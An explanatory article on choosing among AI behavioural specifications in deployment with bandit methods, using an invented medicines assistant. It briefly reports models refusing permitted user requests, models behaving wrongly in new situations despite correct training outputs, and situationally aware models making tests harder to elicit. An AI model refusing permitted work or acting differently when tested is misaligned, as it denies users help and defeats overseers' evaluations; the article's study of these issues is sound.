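# Choosing among candidate behavioural specifications in deployment when trying the wrong one does harm

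## Written specifications and the need to choose between them

A behavioural specification is a written description of how an AI system should behave. It may be a few lines of instructions or a public document with several hundred rules. Companies use specifications to train language models (the programs behind chatbots), to steer them during use, and to check afterwards whether they behaved as intended. An operator, meaning the company or public body that runs an AI service, may have several specifications available without knowing which will serve its users best. It can leave the choice to a selector, a learning procedure that picks a specification for each conversation and adjusts its later choices according to how the conversation turns out. Statisticians have studied such choices for decades, often in settings where a bad choice loses a click or a sale. Trying every candidate to see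 how it does is a poor plan when a bad choice can injure someone.

### Kinds of specification

The simplest written specification is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. A pharmacy chain might instruct the model to answer only questions about medicines and never to name a dose. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "system message" covers only text that OpenAI inserts, and companies building on its models put their instructions in a "developer message". In everyday use, "system prompt" means either. The model reads the prompt afresh with each conversation, so an operator can replace it in seconds without retraining, which is convenient for a selector.

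A model spec, or constitution, is a document in which an AI developer sets out how all its models should behave. OpenAI has published one since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Developers use these documents in training, so changes to them take time to affect a model's behaviour. The 2025 version of OpenAI's document gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which are, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override root-level or system-level instructions, whereas context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. If two root-level principles conflict, it should default to inaction.

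OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the purpose is to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still considers the result a set of rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

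Logical rules are the strictest kind. Each rule pairs a condition with a required behaviour (for example, if the patient is under twelve and the question concerns a dose, refer to a pharmacist), and a program can check mechanically whether two rules clash if they are written in a formal language. But some meaning is lost. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that model specs depend on the difference between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions that formal languages oversimplify. As a compromise, they broke the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with an authority level, a precondition and a postcondition, but left the conditions in English. Nearly half of the rules (190) have root-level authority.

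### Three faults

A model can follow a specification perfectly and still leave people worse off if the specification prescribes the wrong thing. An example from Claude's constitution, quoted in Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?*, is a model that follows the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even in unusual cases where a referral does the person no good. Anthropic also worries that training a model on such a rule would affect its behaviour more broadly, making it more concerned with protecting itself than with the person it is talking to.

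A specification can also leave a case open, or contain two instructions that nobody could obey at once. Suppose a user pastes in some code, asks for comments to be added, and wants only the code back. One principle in the OpenAI document requires the model to leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change. Another requires it to produce code that runs. Each principle is sensible by itself, but Xie and colleagues observe that if the user's code has a syntax error, every possible reply breaks one of them.

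Another problem is disobedience, where the specification is sound but the model doesn't follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for this. Training may lag behind the latest revision, may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI's examples of "execution errors" in 2025 included an incorrect medication dosage. Developers look for disobedience with test suites such as the one Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

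These faults need different repairs (rewriting, clarifying, retraining), but a selector cannot tell them apart because it sees only how conversations turned out under each candidate. It therefore learns how well a specification works when one particular model carries it out. A well-written candidate that the model follows badly will rank below a crude one that it follows well. That ranking is right for the user in the conversation, but it may not hold after the operator next upgrades the model.

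### How common the faults in the text are

The largest attempt to find gaps and contradictions is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier research had drawn from real conversations with Claude. They sampled 150,000 pairs at random and had three language models write user requests in which serving one value means giving up some of the other. For each request they added two variants in which the user already favours one of the values. After discarding failures they had over 410,000 scenarios, from which they took a varied subset of about 300,000.

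Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each scenario. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale for each scenario from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the scenario's two values had the wider spread. At least one pair of models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

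This alone proves little about any one document, because the models come from four companies that train them differently. A sharper test used five OpenAI models, all trained towards the same spec. Three models served as graders: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five under test. Each grader used the whole spec to judge whether an answer complied, and the majority verdict counted. All five models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios. Where the five disagreed strongly with one another, they all failed in 5.1% of scenarios, or 4.6 times as often. Sampling across the range of disagreement gave a steeper gradient, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. Five very different answers ought to include at least one that complies, so when none does, the spec itself may be at fault.

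Reading such cases, Zhang and colleagues found direct contradictions. Whenever a request was risky but might come from a legitimate researcher, helping broke the safety rules and refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". They also found that, when asked how to build a self-defence weapon from household items, all the OpenAI models declined to explain firearms, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The graders passed every answer. A response can therefore comply fully with a candidate specification that leaves open most of what makes an answer useful.

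The graders also disagreed with each other. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model under test declined. Gemini passed the refusal on the grounds that an assistant may push back against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude flagged it because the spec lets users transform their own material. An operator who plans to feed automatic compliance verdicts to a selector should expect graders to disagree like this often.

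Disagreement among models may not come entirely from the specification's text. In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues concede that differences in pretraining and alignment methods also contribute, that the values came from Claude's traffic, and that Claude models did most of the judging. Xie and colleagues argue that models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification, and that a real contradiction in it produces no visible disagreement if every model resolves it the same way.

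The researchers instead audited the text itself, using a language model to search for contradictions between rules at the same level of authority. They accepted a report only if it included a concrete situation, an argument that no reply could satisfy both rules, and an argument that nothing elsewhere in the document settled the matter. The model produced 13 such reports, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will read. One rule forbids comment, and another requires the model to flag the false premise. When the researchers stopped requiring the arguments, the same model reported 221 contradictions, but only three turned out to be real.

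The 2025 study reported thousands of contradictions and ambiguities, but it counted scenarios under a 2025 text and included those where the text was merely vague. The five are pairs of rules in an August 2026 text that cannot both hold. Taking the two counts together, outright contradictions seem to be few and the room for interpretation large. Choosing between candidates helps most where a specification is vague, because an operator can write several texts that each settle the open question differently and then see which works.

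### Why the choice may have to wait for use

One obstacle to settling everything before release is that contexts differ. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's spec but disagreed in enough places for OpenAI to change it. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, leaving those decisions to be made during the conversation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI argued that the right manner of answering varies with language, culture and person, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence for it.

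Norms also change over time. New products and new groups of users have led OpenAI to add rules, including some for autonomous agents and for people under 18, and OpenAI describes the text as usually aiming zero to three months ahead of its current models. Existing rules can also change rank. thezvi notes that controlling side effects, formerly a root-level principle, became a user-level one in October 2026, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Evidence that a selector gathered under last year's norms may therefore not bear on the choice it faces now.

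Tests before release also miss some problems. OpenAI writes that some edge cases only show up at scale. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) observes that a careful reader could in principle find the ambiguities in a constitution by checking every interaction between rules, but that this takes enormous effort and any remaining ambiguities stay hidden until real traffic exposes them. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that as models become more aware of their situation, it may get harder to elicit the behaviour a test is meant to measure. It recommends monitoring after release.

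People can choose between specifications without a machine, and already do, by reading complaints and editing the text. An automated selector is faster and can weigh far more conversations than any committee, but it gets its evidence by trying candidate specifications on people.

### A medicines assistant with three candidates

In an invented example, a health service runs an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines, and staff have drafted three system prompts for it. The figures below are the true long-run rates, which are unavailable to the selector.

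| Candidate | What the assistant does | Helpful answers | Serious harms per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refers every question to a pharmacist | 50% | 1 |
| B | Gives the information in the medicine's leaflet, with warnings | 70% | 2 |
| C | Works out a dose tailored to the person | 75% | 40 |

A serious harm here is something like a hospital admission. Even A causes a few, because some people who need advice at midnight wait until the pharmacy opens. The operator allows at most 5 serious harms per 10,000 conversations. Anyone who could see the table would choose B, the most helpful candidate within that limit.

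The selector has to work from outcomes, and the harms are slow to appear. Under C, the most dangerous candidate, a serious harm occurs on average once in 250 conversations. A trial of 100 conversations would therefore have a 0.996^100, or about 67%, chance of showing no serious harm. Helpfulness is visible much sooner, and it is what the usual learning methods would count.

### The bandit problem

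Those methods come from the study of bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists choosing prompts for language models among the current uses of bandit methods.

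In a bandit problem, the learner has a fixed set of options, here A, B and C. Each option *k* has an average reward μₖ that the learner does not know, where the reward is 1 for a helpful answer and 0 otherwise. In each round the learner picks one option and sees only that option's reward. If the assistant refers a user to a pharmacist under A, nobody finds out whether C's answer would have helped the same user. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a forecaster who said "rain" still learns whether "sun" would have been right.

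Partial feedback creates a trap. Suppose the selector tries each candidate once, and only A's answer happens to help. A selector that always takes the best average so far will now use A for ever, because A's average can never fall to zero and the others never get another chance. To escape, it must sometimes use a candidate partly in order to learn how good it is. That is exploration, and it has a cost, which the theory measures as regret: the total shortfall against always using the best option. Over *T* rounds, with μ* for the best average and *a*ₜ for the option picked in round *t*,

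$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

C is best if judged on helpfulness alone, and by that measure each conversation under A adds 0.25 to the regret and each one under B adds 0.05. A selector that gave each candidate 300 conversations would have a regret of 75 + 15 = 90 helpful answers forgone.

One standard way to keep regret low is the upper confidence bound method, or UCB. For each option the learner computes the highest average that the evidence still makes plausible, and it picks the option for which this figure is greatest. In the common version, with μ̂ₖ for the average observed so far and *n*ₖ for the number of times the learner has used option *k*, the choice in round *t* is

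$$a_t = \arg\max_k \left( \hat{\mu}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}} \right)$$

The square root is a bonus for specifications with few trials, and it shrinks as *n*ₖ grows. If, after 100 conversations, A has helped in 35 of 70, B in 14 of 20 and C in 6 of 10, the scores are about 0.86 for A, 1.38 for B and 1.56 for C. The selector picks C, whose record so far is worse than B's, because C has had the fewest trials. Theorists use the term "optimism" for treating an uncertain quantity as if it were as good as the evidence allows.

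Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, gets its exploration from chance. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's true average, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 and 1, after *s*ₖ successes and *f*ₖ failures, the usual draw is

$$\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s_k,\; 1+f_k)$$

A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1, wide when there are few observations and narrow when there are many. With the tallies above, C's draw beats B's roughly three times in ten, so the selector still tries C occasionally, and will try it more often if C's record improves.

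With both methods, regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, so the average loss per conversation approaches zero. Mathematicians proved this for abstract options with fixed averages, not for written specifications, and a real assistant's averages may well drift. Chen and colleagues describe variants for more complicated conditions: contextual bandits, in which the best option depends on who is asking, and non-stationary bandits, in which the averages change over time.

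Suppose UCB chooses the medicines assistant's specification for each of 100,000 conversations, with helpfulness as the only reward. An approximate solution of the formula, using the rates in the table, has it choosing A about 300 times, B about 5,000 times, and C for the remaining 94,000 or so. Its regret is about 350 helpful answers, which is very good by the theory's standard, but about 380 people come to serious harm, compared with the 50 that the operator's limit would have allowed.

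## How a system can learn which specification to follow

In the medicines example, the selector counted only helpful answers and settled on the most dangerous candidate. An obvious remedy is to score safety too. *Steering Frozen LLMs*, by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), describes a selector that learns from both scores. (This is a different team from the one that stress-tested model specs.) The paper is the most direct study of how a system can learn, during use, which system prompt a model should follow. The selector is called CCLUB, short for Consensus Clustering LinUCB Bandit. The language model stays "frozen", meaning that nobody retrains it, so only the prompt changes from one conversation to the next.

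### Two scores and a weight

The operator first fixes a pool of candidate prompts. When a query arrives, CCLUB picks one of them and the model answers under it. One program then rates the answer's usefulness and another its safety, each from 0 to 1. A weight *w*, also between 0 and 1, determines how much usefulness counts. In round *t*, candidate *a* is worth

$$\mu_t(a) = (1-w_t)\,\bar{s}_t(a) + w_t\,\bar{u}_t(a)$$

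where *ū* and *s̄* are the average usefulness and safety of the answers that *a* would produce. The selector has no say in the weight, which comes from a product setting or a regional rule and can change with every query. A children's mode would set it near 0, and a creative-writing tool near 1. CCLUB learns the two scores separately, so it can apply a new weight at once. In the experiments this worked better than learning from a single blended reward.

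With a weighted sum, enough extra usefulness makes up for any loss of safety. If the medicines assistant's safety score is the share of conversations without a serious harm, B scores 0.9998 and C scores 0.9960. C leads by 0.05 on usefulness and trails by 0.0038 on safety, so C has the higher sum whenever usefulness gets more than about 7% of the total weight. To get B, the operator would have to know that usefulness should get less than that, which depends on harm rates nobody has measured yet.

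In an appendix, the researchers describe an alternative they did not test, choosing the most useful prompt whose average safety reaches some threshold. They argue that varying the threshold amounts to varying the weight, but that isn't quite right for a finite pool. If B helped in 50.5% of conversations instead of 70%, it would still be the most helpful candidate within the operator's limit on harm, but no weight would select it, because the sum would favour A below a weight of about 0.015 and C above it.

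*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) reports tests with a limit on answer length and a pool of 100 prompts. Given enough trials per prompt, its bandit methods recovered more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's usefulness in one setting and more than 90% in another, compared with 20% to 50% for the baseline method. But slightly exceeding a length limit harms nobody, and the scoring tolerated slight breaches.

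### Which queries can share evidence

Users rarely ask exactly the same thing twice, so a selector has to apply what it learned from one query to similar ones. But similarity of topic is a poor guide to risk. A program that compares sentences by wording and subject rates "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb" as similar. CCLUB therefore describes each query with two lists of numbers, one representing its topic and one taken from inside a safety classifier. A standard clustering method then sorts the queries into groups.

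CCLUB decides which groups may learn from each other by keeping two networks of groups, one for usefulness and one for safety. Every group starts out linked to every other in both networks. After each conversation, CCLUB updates its estimates of which kinds of prompt are useful and which are safe for the group involved. If two groups' estimates for usefulness or safety then differ by more than their combined margins of error, CCLUB cuts the link between them in the corresponding network. Groups pool data only through links that remain in both networks, so two groups should eventually stop sharing if the same prompts are useful for both but safe for only one.

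The researchers describe this rule as a "hard safety gate", but CCLUB starts with all groups linked. Until it has seen enough answers to tell the groups apart, results from cake queries influence the choice of prompt for bomb queries. If group 1 is still linked to group 2, and group 2 to group 3, all three share data even after CCLUB has cut the link between 1 and 3. When a query is unlike any before it, CCLUB creates a new group for it and links that group to all the others. A stricter design would start with no links and add one only when evidence showed that two groups were alike, but it would learn more slowly.

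CCLUB never restores a link or discards an old score. Zhang, Dai and colleagues motivate their work partly by norms that shift over time, but CCLUB can adapt immediately only to a change in the weight. If society's view of what counts as a safe answer changed, CCLUB's estimates would still include years of old scores.

### The formula and its guarantee

CCLUB also generalises across prompts. It describes each prompt by 256 numbers, half related to usefulness and half to safety. Each number measures how closely the prompt's wording matches a direction such as "more safety caution", which the researchers extracted from judges' comments on good and bad answers. They assume that both scores are linear functions of these numbers, so trying one prompt also gives information about similar prompts. The "LinUCB" in the method's name refers to the upper confidence bound method for linear rewards.

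For each score *o* (usefulness *u* or safety *s*), CCLUB computes

$$\mathrm{UCB}^o_t(a) = x_a^\top \hat{\theta}^o + \beta\sqrt{x_a^\top (A^o)^{-1} x_a}$$

Here *x*ₐ is the prompt's list of features and *θ̂* holds the weights that CCLUB has estimated for those features from the pooled data. The matrix *A* records which combinations of features it has already tried. The first term is the expected score, and the second is a bonus that is large for prompts unlike any tried so far. CCLUB then picks the prompt with the highest value of

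$$w_t\,\mathrm{UCB}^u_t(a) + (1-w_t)\,\mathrm{UCB}^s_t(a)$$

The researchers proved that the expected regret after *T* conversations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{p_{\min}\,\gamma^2\,\lambda_x}\log T + d\sqrt{MT}\,\log T$$

The first term is the loss incurred while finding out which groups belong together. It rises with the number of features *d*, and when the rarest group seldom appears (small *p*ₘᵢₙ) or different kinds of group are hard to tell apart (small *γ*). The second term is the loss incurred while learning the best prompt for each of the *M* kinds of group. Both terms grow more slowly than *T*.

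The remaining symbol, *λ*ₓ, measures how well random trials from the pool cover every direction in the space of features, and the proof requires it to be greater than zero. In the experiment it is zero, because the pool's 90 prompts can cover at most 90 of the 256 independent directions. The first term therefore has no finite value, and the theorem as published does not apply to the system the researchers tested. Using fewer features might fix this.

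### What the experiment found

Zhang, Dai and colleagues built the pool by asking several language models to write ten system prompts each, one per strategy. One strategy has the model sort the request into a list of forbidden categories before answering. Another has it draft an answer and criticise the draft against general principles, and a third puts a warning before anything borderline. The instructions to the prompt writers also set non-negotiable rules, including the refusal of illegal or unsafe requests. The 90 candidates therefore differ mainly in style and in how they treat doubtful cases, and none was deliberately made dangerous.

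The frozen model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers sampled 6,000 queries from two public datasets, and about 42% of the queries were labelled with a category of harm, most often violence. They sorted the queries into 50 groups and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. A reward model scored each answer's usefulness, and the safety score was a guard model's estimate of the probability that the answer was safe. The study used no human raters and sent no answers to users.

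CCLUB collected 5.04% more reward than the strongest baseline, which ran LinUCB separately for each group, and 10.98% more than the best baseline that did not use groups. Learning by group therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, and sharing between groups for the rest.

The paper's comparison of CCLUB with ε-greedy, a simple rule that usually takes the prompt with the best record but picks at random one time in ten, is less favourable. With 50 groups and 5,000 conversations, CCLUB's total reward was 2,623.3 and ε-greedy's was 2,619.5, a lead of 0.14% that is well within the margin of error. With 100 or 200 groups, the lead was just over 1%. CCLUB did better in a different test. The researchers trained both selectors on past data, stopped the learning and compared each choice with the best prompt for that query. CCLUB fell short by 0.270 on average and ε-greedy by 0.308. Both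 shortfalls are large on a scale from 0 to 1, though no selector that works by groups could match a choice made separately for every query.

### Harm during the learning

Zhang, Dai and colleagues write that ordinary exploration, such as trying options at random, is unacceptable in high-stakes use because it may cause severe safety violations, and that a learner must keep to a strict safety constraint throughout. CCLUB has no such constraint. Its published procedure starts by picking prompts uniformly at random, because the proof relies on varied data to separate the groups. In the medicines example, choosing randomly among A, B and C would cause about 14 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, nearly three times the operator's limit.

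CCLUB then chooses optimistically, adding a margin for uncertainty to its estimates of both safety and usefulness. Suppose one prompt has an estimated safety of 0.93 with a margin of 0.01, and another, barely tried, has 0.80 with a margin of 0.15. CCLUB scores their safety at 0.94 and 0.95, so it ranks the second as safer. A pessimistic selector would subtract the margins, giving 0.92 and 0.65, and prefer the first. An operator can shorten the risky period by starting CCLUB from logged conversations, but the regret theorem applies to the case without them.

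The researchers don't report how many unsafe answers this produced, either in the paper or in its appendices. They report total reward, average reward and the shortfall from the best prompt, all of which combine the usefulness and safety scores, so a gain in usefulness could hide a loss of safety. They also observe that safety scores cluster near 1, so a dangerous minority of answers would barely show in an average. The guard model rated every answer, so they could have counted those below some threshold. The experiment is good evidence that CCLUB learns efficiently, but it doesn't establish whether it does so safely.

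The tests also used single queries. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that many attackers work over several turns, reframing the conversation before asking for what they want. They suggest tracking risk across turns but did not try it. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that researchers in the field test many exploration schemes in simplified settings, and that these schemes may fail where safety is critical.

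*Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (2026) describes a comparable system that runs in production. A router chooses among families of prompts, and among versions within each family, to write evidence documents for disputes between buyers and sellers. Feedback changes the prompts themselves, whereas CCLUB's pool is fixed. The system keeps an audit record of each change, which would help an operator trace a harmful answer to the wording behind it. The evaluation compared matched cases instead of assigning prompts at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of any improvement.

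### Choosing a standard for training

Bandit methods can also choose what a model learns from. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Reward models differ in which answers they score highly, and a developer may have several without knowing which suits the task. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses LinUCB to pick one reward model for each batch of training questions. The language model writes several answers to each question, the reward model ranks them, and training pushes the language model towards the higher-ranked ones. LinUCB then updates its estimate of how well that reward model works on such questions.

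With this method, Llama-3-8B, a small model of the time, averaged 1.45 percentage points higher accuracy on three reasoning datasets than when trained with the best single reward model. It averaged 2.67 points higher than when trained with all the reward models' scores combined, and training took about half as long.

The bandit's feedback was the negative of the training loss. The loss is low when the language model learns to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones confidently, which mostly indicates that the reward model ranks clearly and consistently. A reward model that consistently preferred overconfident advice about doses would also produce a low loss. When exploration happens in training, bad choices occur before release, so no user is exposed to them. But their effects remain in the model's weights, and an operator cannot remove those effects by switching prompts.

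### The text between prompt and outcome

CCLUB credits each score to the prompt, but it is the text that affects the user, and one prompt can produce a careful answer in one conversation and a careless one in the next. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) includes the generated text in the learning problem. Its method, GAMBITTS, keeps two models. One predicts a few features of the text each prompt will produce for a given user, such as optimism or formality. The other predicts how the user will respond to text with those features. In each round, GAMBITTS draws a plausible version of both models, as in Thompson sampling, calculates every prompt's expected reward under that draw, and picks the prompt with the highest.

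Responses to one prompt then carry information about the others. If optimistic messages help, the selector raises its estimate for every prompt that tends to produce them, including prompts it has never used.

An operator can also learn the first model by running each prompt many times without sending the outputs to users. Brooks and colleagues proved that if the model learned this way is accurate enough and rewards are linear in the text features, regret is at most of the order of *σ*₂*d*√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of text features and *σ*₂ is the noise in users' responses. The corresponding bound for standard Thompson sampling is (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)√(*CKT*), where *K* is the number of prompts, *C* is the number of kinds of user, and *σ*₁ is the variation that comes from the generated text. Only the second bound grows with the number of prompts, so the method is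 most useful when there are many. For the three medicines prompts and one kind of user, √(*CK*) is about 1.7, so if *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ were equal, the proven advantage would disappear with more than three text features.

The researchers tested GAMBITTS in simulation, with user data modelled on a 2023 mental-health study of medical interns and supportive messages written by Llama 3.1. When the method tracked optimism, the feature that drove the simulated reward, it had lower regret than standard Thompson sampling. When it tracked features only weakly related to optimism, it could do worse. The medicines assistant could have the same problem if its selector tracked tone and clarity, because an answer that recommends a dangerous dose can still be clear and polite.

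GAMBITTS sends every text it generates. Brooks and colleagues note that some uses may need a safety check or filter before delivery, and that adding one may require new versions of the method and new proofs. Separating the prompt from the text still helps with safety, since an operator who can generate answers without sending them can check them for dangerous doses first.

### Candidates that change

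The discussion so far has assumed that each candidate stays the same while the selector learns about it. In practice, an operator may edit a specification, or the system that follows it may adapt to users. Research on online model selection deals with candidates that are themselves learning algorithms. Its results are about learning agents in general, and nobody has proved them for written specifications.

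*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) gives each candidate a presumed bound on the regret it will accumulate over a given number of turns. The selector gives each turn to the candidate whose bound is currently lowest, which keeps the bounds roughly level. If all *M* candidates stay within their bounds, total regret is at most about *M* times the best candidate's bound. The selector eliminates a candidate when its rewards are too low, compared with the others', for its bound to be true. The analysis assumes that at least one candidate stays within its bound.

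Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, tested a later version, D³RB, which estimates the bounds from observed rewards. They also showed how UCB, an ordinary bandit method, can fail when the candidates change. They ran five agents, identical except for how large a step each took when learning, on simulated control tasks. UCB did best at first, but it settled on an agent that was best only early on, and its reward levelled off.

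Balancing avoids that mistake by continuing to give turns to candidates that look poor, but in some deployments those turns can injure people. In four Atari games, D³RB chose among three agents, one of which failed in almost all of the games when it ran alone. That agent still received 19% to 28% of the turns. If the medicines selector gave C a fifth of its conversations, C alone would cause 8 serious harms per 10,000 conversations overall, above the limit of 5.

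### When every candidate is wrong

Regret compares a selector with the best candidate in its pool, so a selector can reach zero regret and still injure people if every candidate is harmful. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling when all of the selector's theories about what works are false. In each round, the selector draws one theory according to its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that theory. The candidates in the paper are models of reward, not written specifications, and the worked example is a firm setting prices.

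In the medicines setting, for example, suppose the selector's objective is user satisfaction, scored out of 10, and it has two theories about the average score under B and C. The numbers are invented.

| | Satisfaction under B | Satisfaction under C | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Theory 2 | 6.5 | 2 | B |
| Truth | 7 | 5 | B |

When the selector draws Theory 1, it uses C, and satisfaction is about 5, as Theory 1 predicts. The selector then assigns Theory 1 a higher probability and uses C more often. Theory 1 is badly wrong about B, but only conversations under B could reveal that, and they become rarer and eventually stop. Results under B strengthen Theory 2 in the same way. The selector settles permanently on one theory, and which one depends on chance in the early conversations. If it settles on Theory 1, users lose two points of satisfaction in every later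 conversation, and further data does not correct the error.

Dai and colleagues make this precise with a quantity Δᵢ for each option *i*. It is the average change in the log-odds of the first theory against the second each time the selector uses that option:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}(g_i \,\|\, f_{2,i}) - \mathrm{KL}(g_i \,\|\, f_{1,i})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly a theory's predictions *f* fit the true distribution *g*. When scores are normally distributed with variance 1, Δᵢ is half the difference between the two theories' squared errors. In the table, Δᵢ is 4.5 under prompt C and about −7.9 under prompt B, so each prompt produces evidence for the theory that recommends it. The researchers call this the self-confirming case.

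If Δ has the same sign under both options, one theory fits better whichever option is used, and the selector settles on that theory even if it recommends the wrong option. In the self-defeating case, each option produces evidence against the theory that recommends it, so the selector never settles and keeps using both options at steady long-run rates. If one option were dangerous, the harm would also continue at a steady rate.

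In the pricing example, a firm that overestimates how strongly customers react to price ends up charging one price permanently, possibly the wrong one, while a firm that underestimates it can swing between two prices forever. When there are many theories with errors of roughly similar size, Dai and colleagues expect selectors usually to settle on one theory or alternate among a few.

Simple Thompson sampling, with a separate Beta distribution for each prompt, avoids this trap because results under C do not change its estimate of B. The danger comes from linking the options through shared assumptions, but those links also let CCLUB and GAMBITTS learn from few trials. CCLUB's linear model is one such assumption, although the lock-in theorems were proved for Thompson sampling and do not cover CCLUB.

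How much harm lock-in does depends on how wrong the theories are. An earlier working paper, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), simulated a selector that assumed rewards followed a smooth curve when the true curve had a kink or a sudden dip. The selector's best guess about the curve did not converge, but its average regret stayed fairly close to that of a selector with correct assumptions. However, the simulated rewards had only mild random noise, and none of the runs included a rare, severe loss like those that C causes.

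## Why harm is a different cost from lost reward

Researchers developed most learning methods in settings where a failed trial does almost no harm. *Trial without Error* (2017) observes that people who train programs to play Atari games don't mind if the programs die millions of times while learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that failures can do much more harm in the real world, and that a bad policy followed consistently may do more damage than random mistakes. A bad specification is a policy of this kind. Under candidate C, for example, the medicines assistant works out a dose for everyone who asks.

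### Four costs of a bad trial

| Cost | Example | Can a regret total represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A less useful answer | Someone who only wants to know whether to take a tablet with food gets a referral to a pharmacist | Yes |
| A bounded harm that the operator can make good | Someone buys the wrong cough syrup on the assistant's advice, and the health service refunds the price | Yes, once someone has set its price |
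| A breach of a fixed limit | Serious harms exceed 5 per 10,000 conversations | No |
| Irreparable harm | A wrong dose causes permanent liver damage | No |

Total regret measures everything in one unit, here helpful answers, so enough helpful answers make up for any loss. That is reasonable for the cough syrup. But an operator that may cause at most 5 serious harms per 10,000 conversations gets no extra allowance for being more helpful, so it has to count harms separately. Subtracting a penalty for each harm can't reliably replace the limit, because for some pools of candidates no penalty selects the candidate that the limit would.

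Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including serious medical errors as well as society-wide disasters. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. If such a harm is counted as a finite loss in the total reward, later successes can offset it, which contradicts the definition. If it is counted as an infinite loss, regret is infinite after the first such harm, so it is the same for a selector that causes one as for a selector that causes a hundred.

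The serious harms in the medicines example are a mixture. Many people leave hospital fully recovered, and some never recover.

### Putting a price on harm

Suppose the operator sets a price anyway and counts each serious harm as the loss of *H* helpful answers. If candidate *k* helps in a share *u*ₖ of conversations and does serious harm in a share *h*ₖ, it is worth

$$v_k = u_k - H h_k$$

per conversation. With *H* = 1, a hospital admission matters no more than an unhelpful referral, and C wins with 0.746 against 0.6998 for B and 0.4999 for A. B overtakes C when 0.0038*H* exceeds 0.05, which happens at about 13 helpful answers per harm. A overtakes B when 0.0001*H* exceeds 0.20, at 2,000.

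Giving a hospital admission the weight of anywhere from 13 to 2,000 answers therefore leads to the same choice as the operator's limit. But many people would say that keeping someone out of hospital is worth more than 2,000 answers about tablets, and at that weight the assistant should refer everyone to a pharmacist. Above 5,000, even A does more harm than good, and the operator should close the service (assuming, implausibly, that nobody comes to harm without it).

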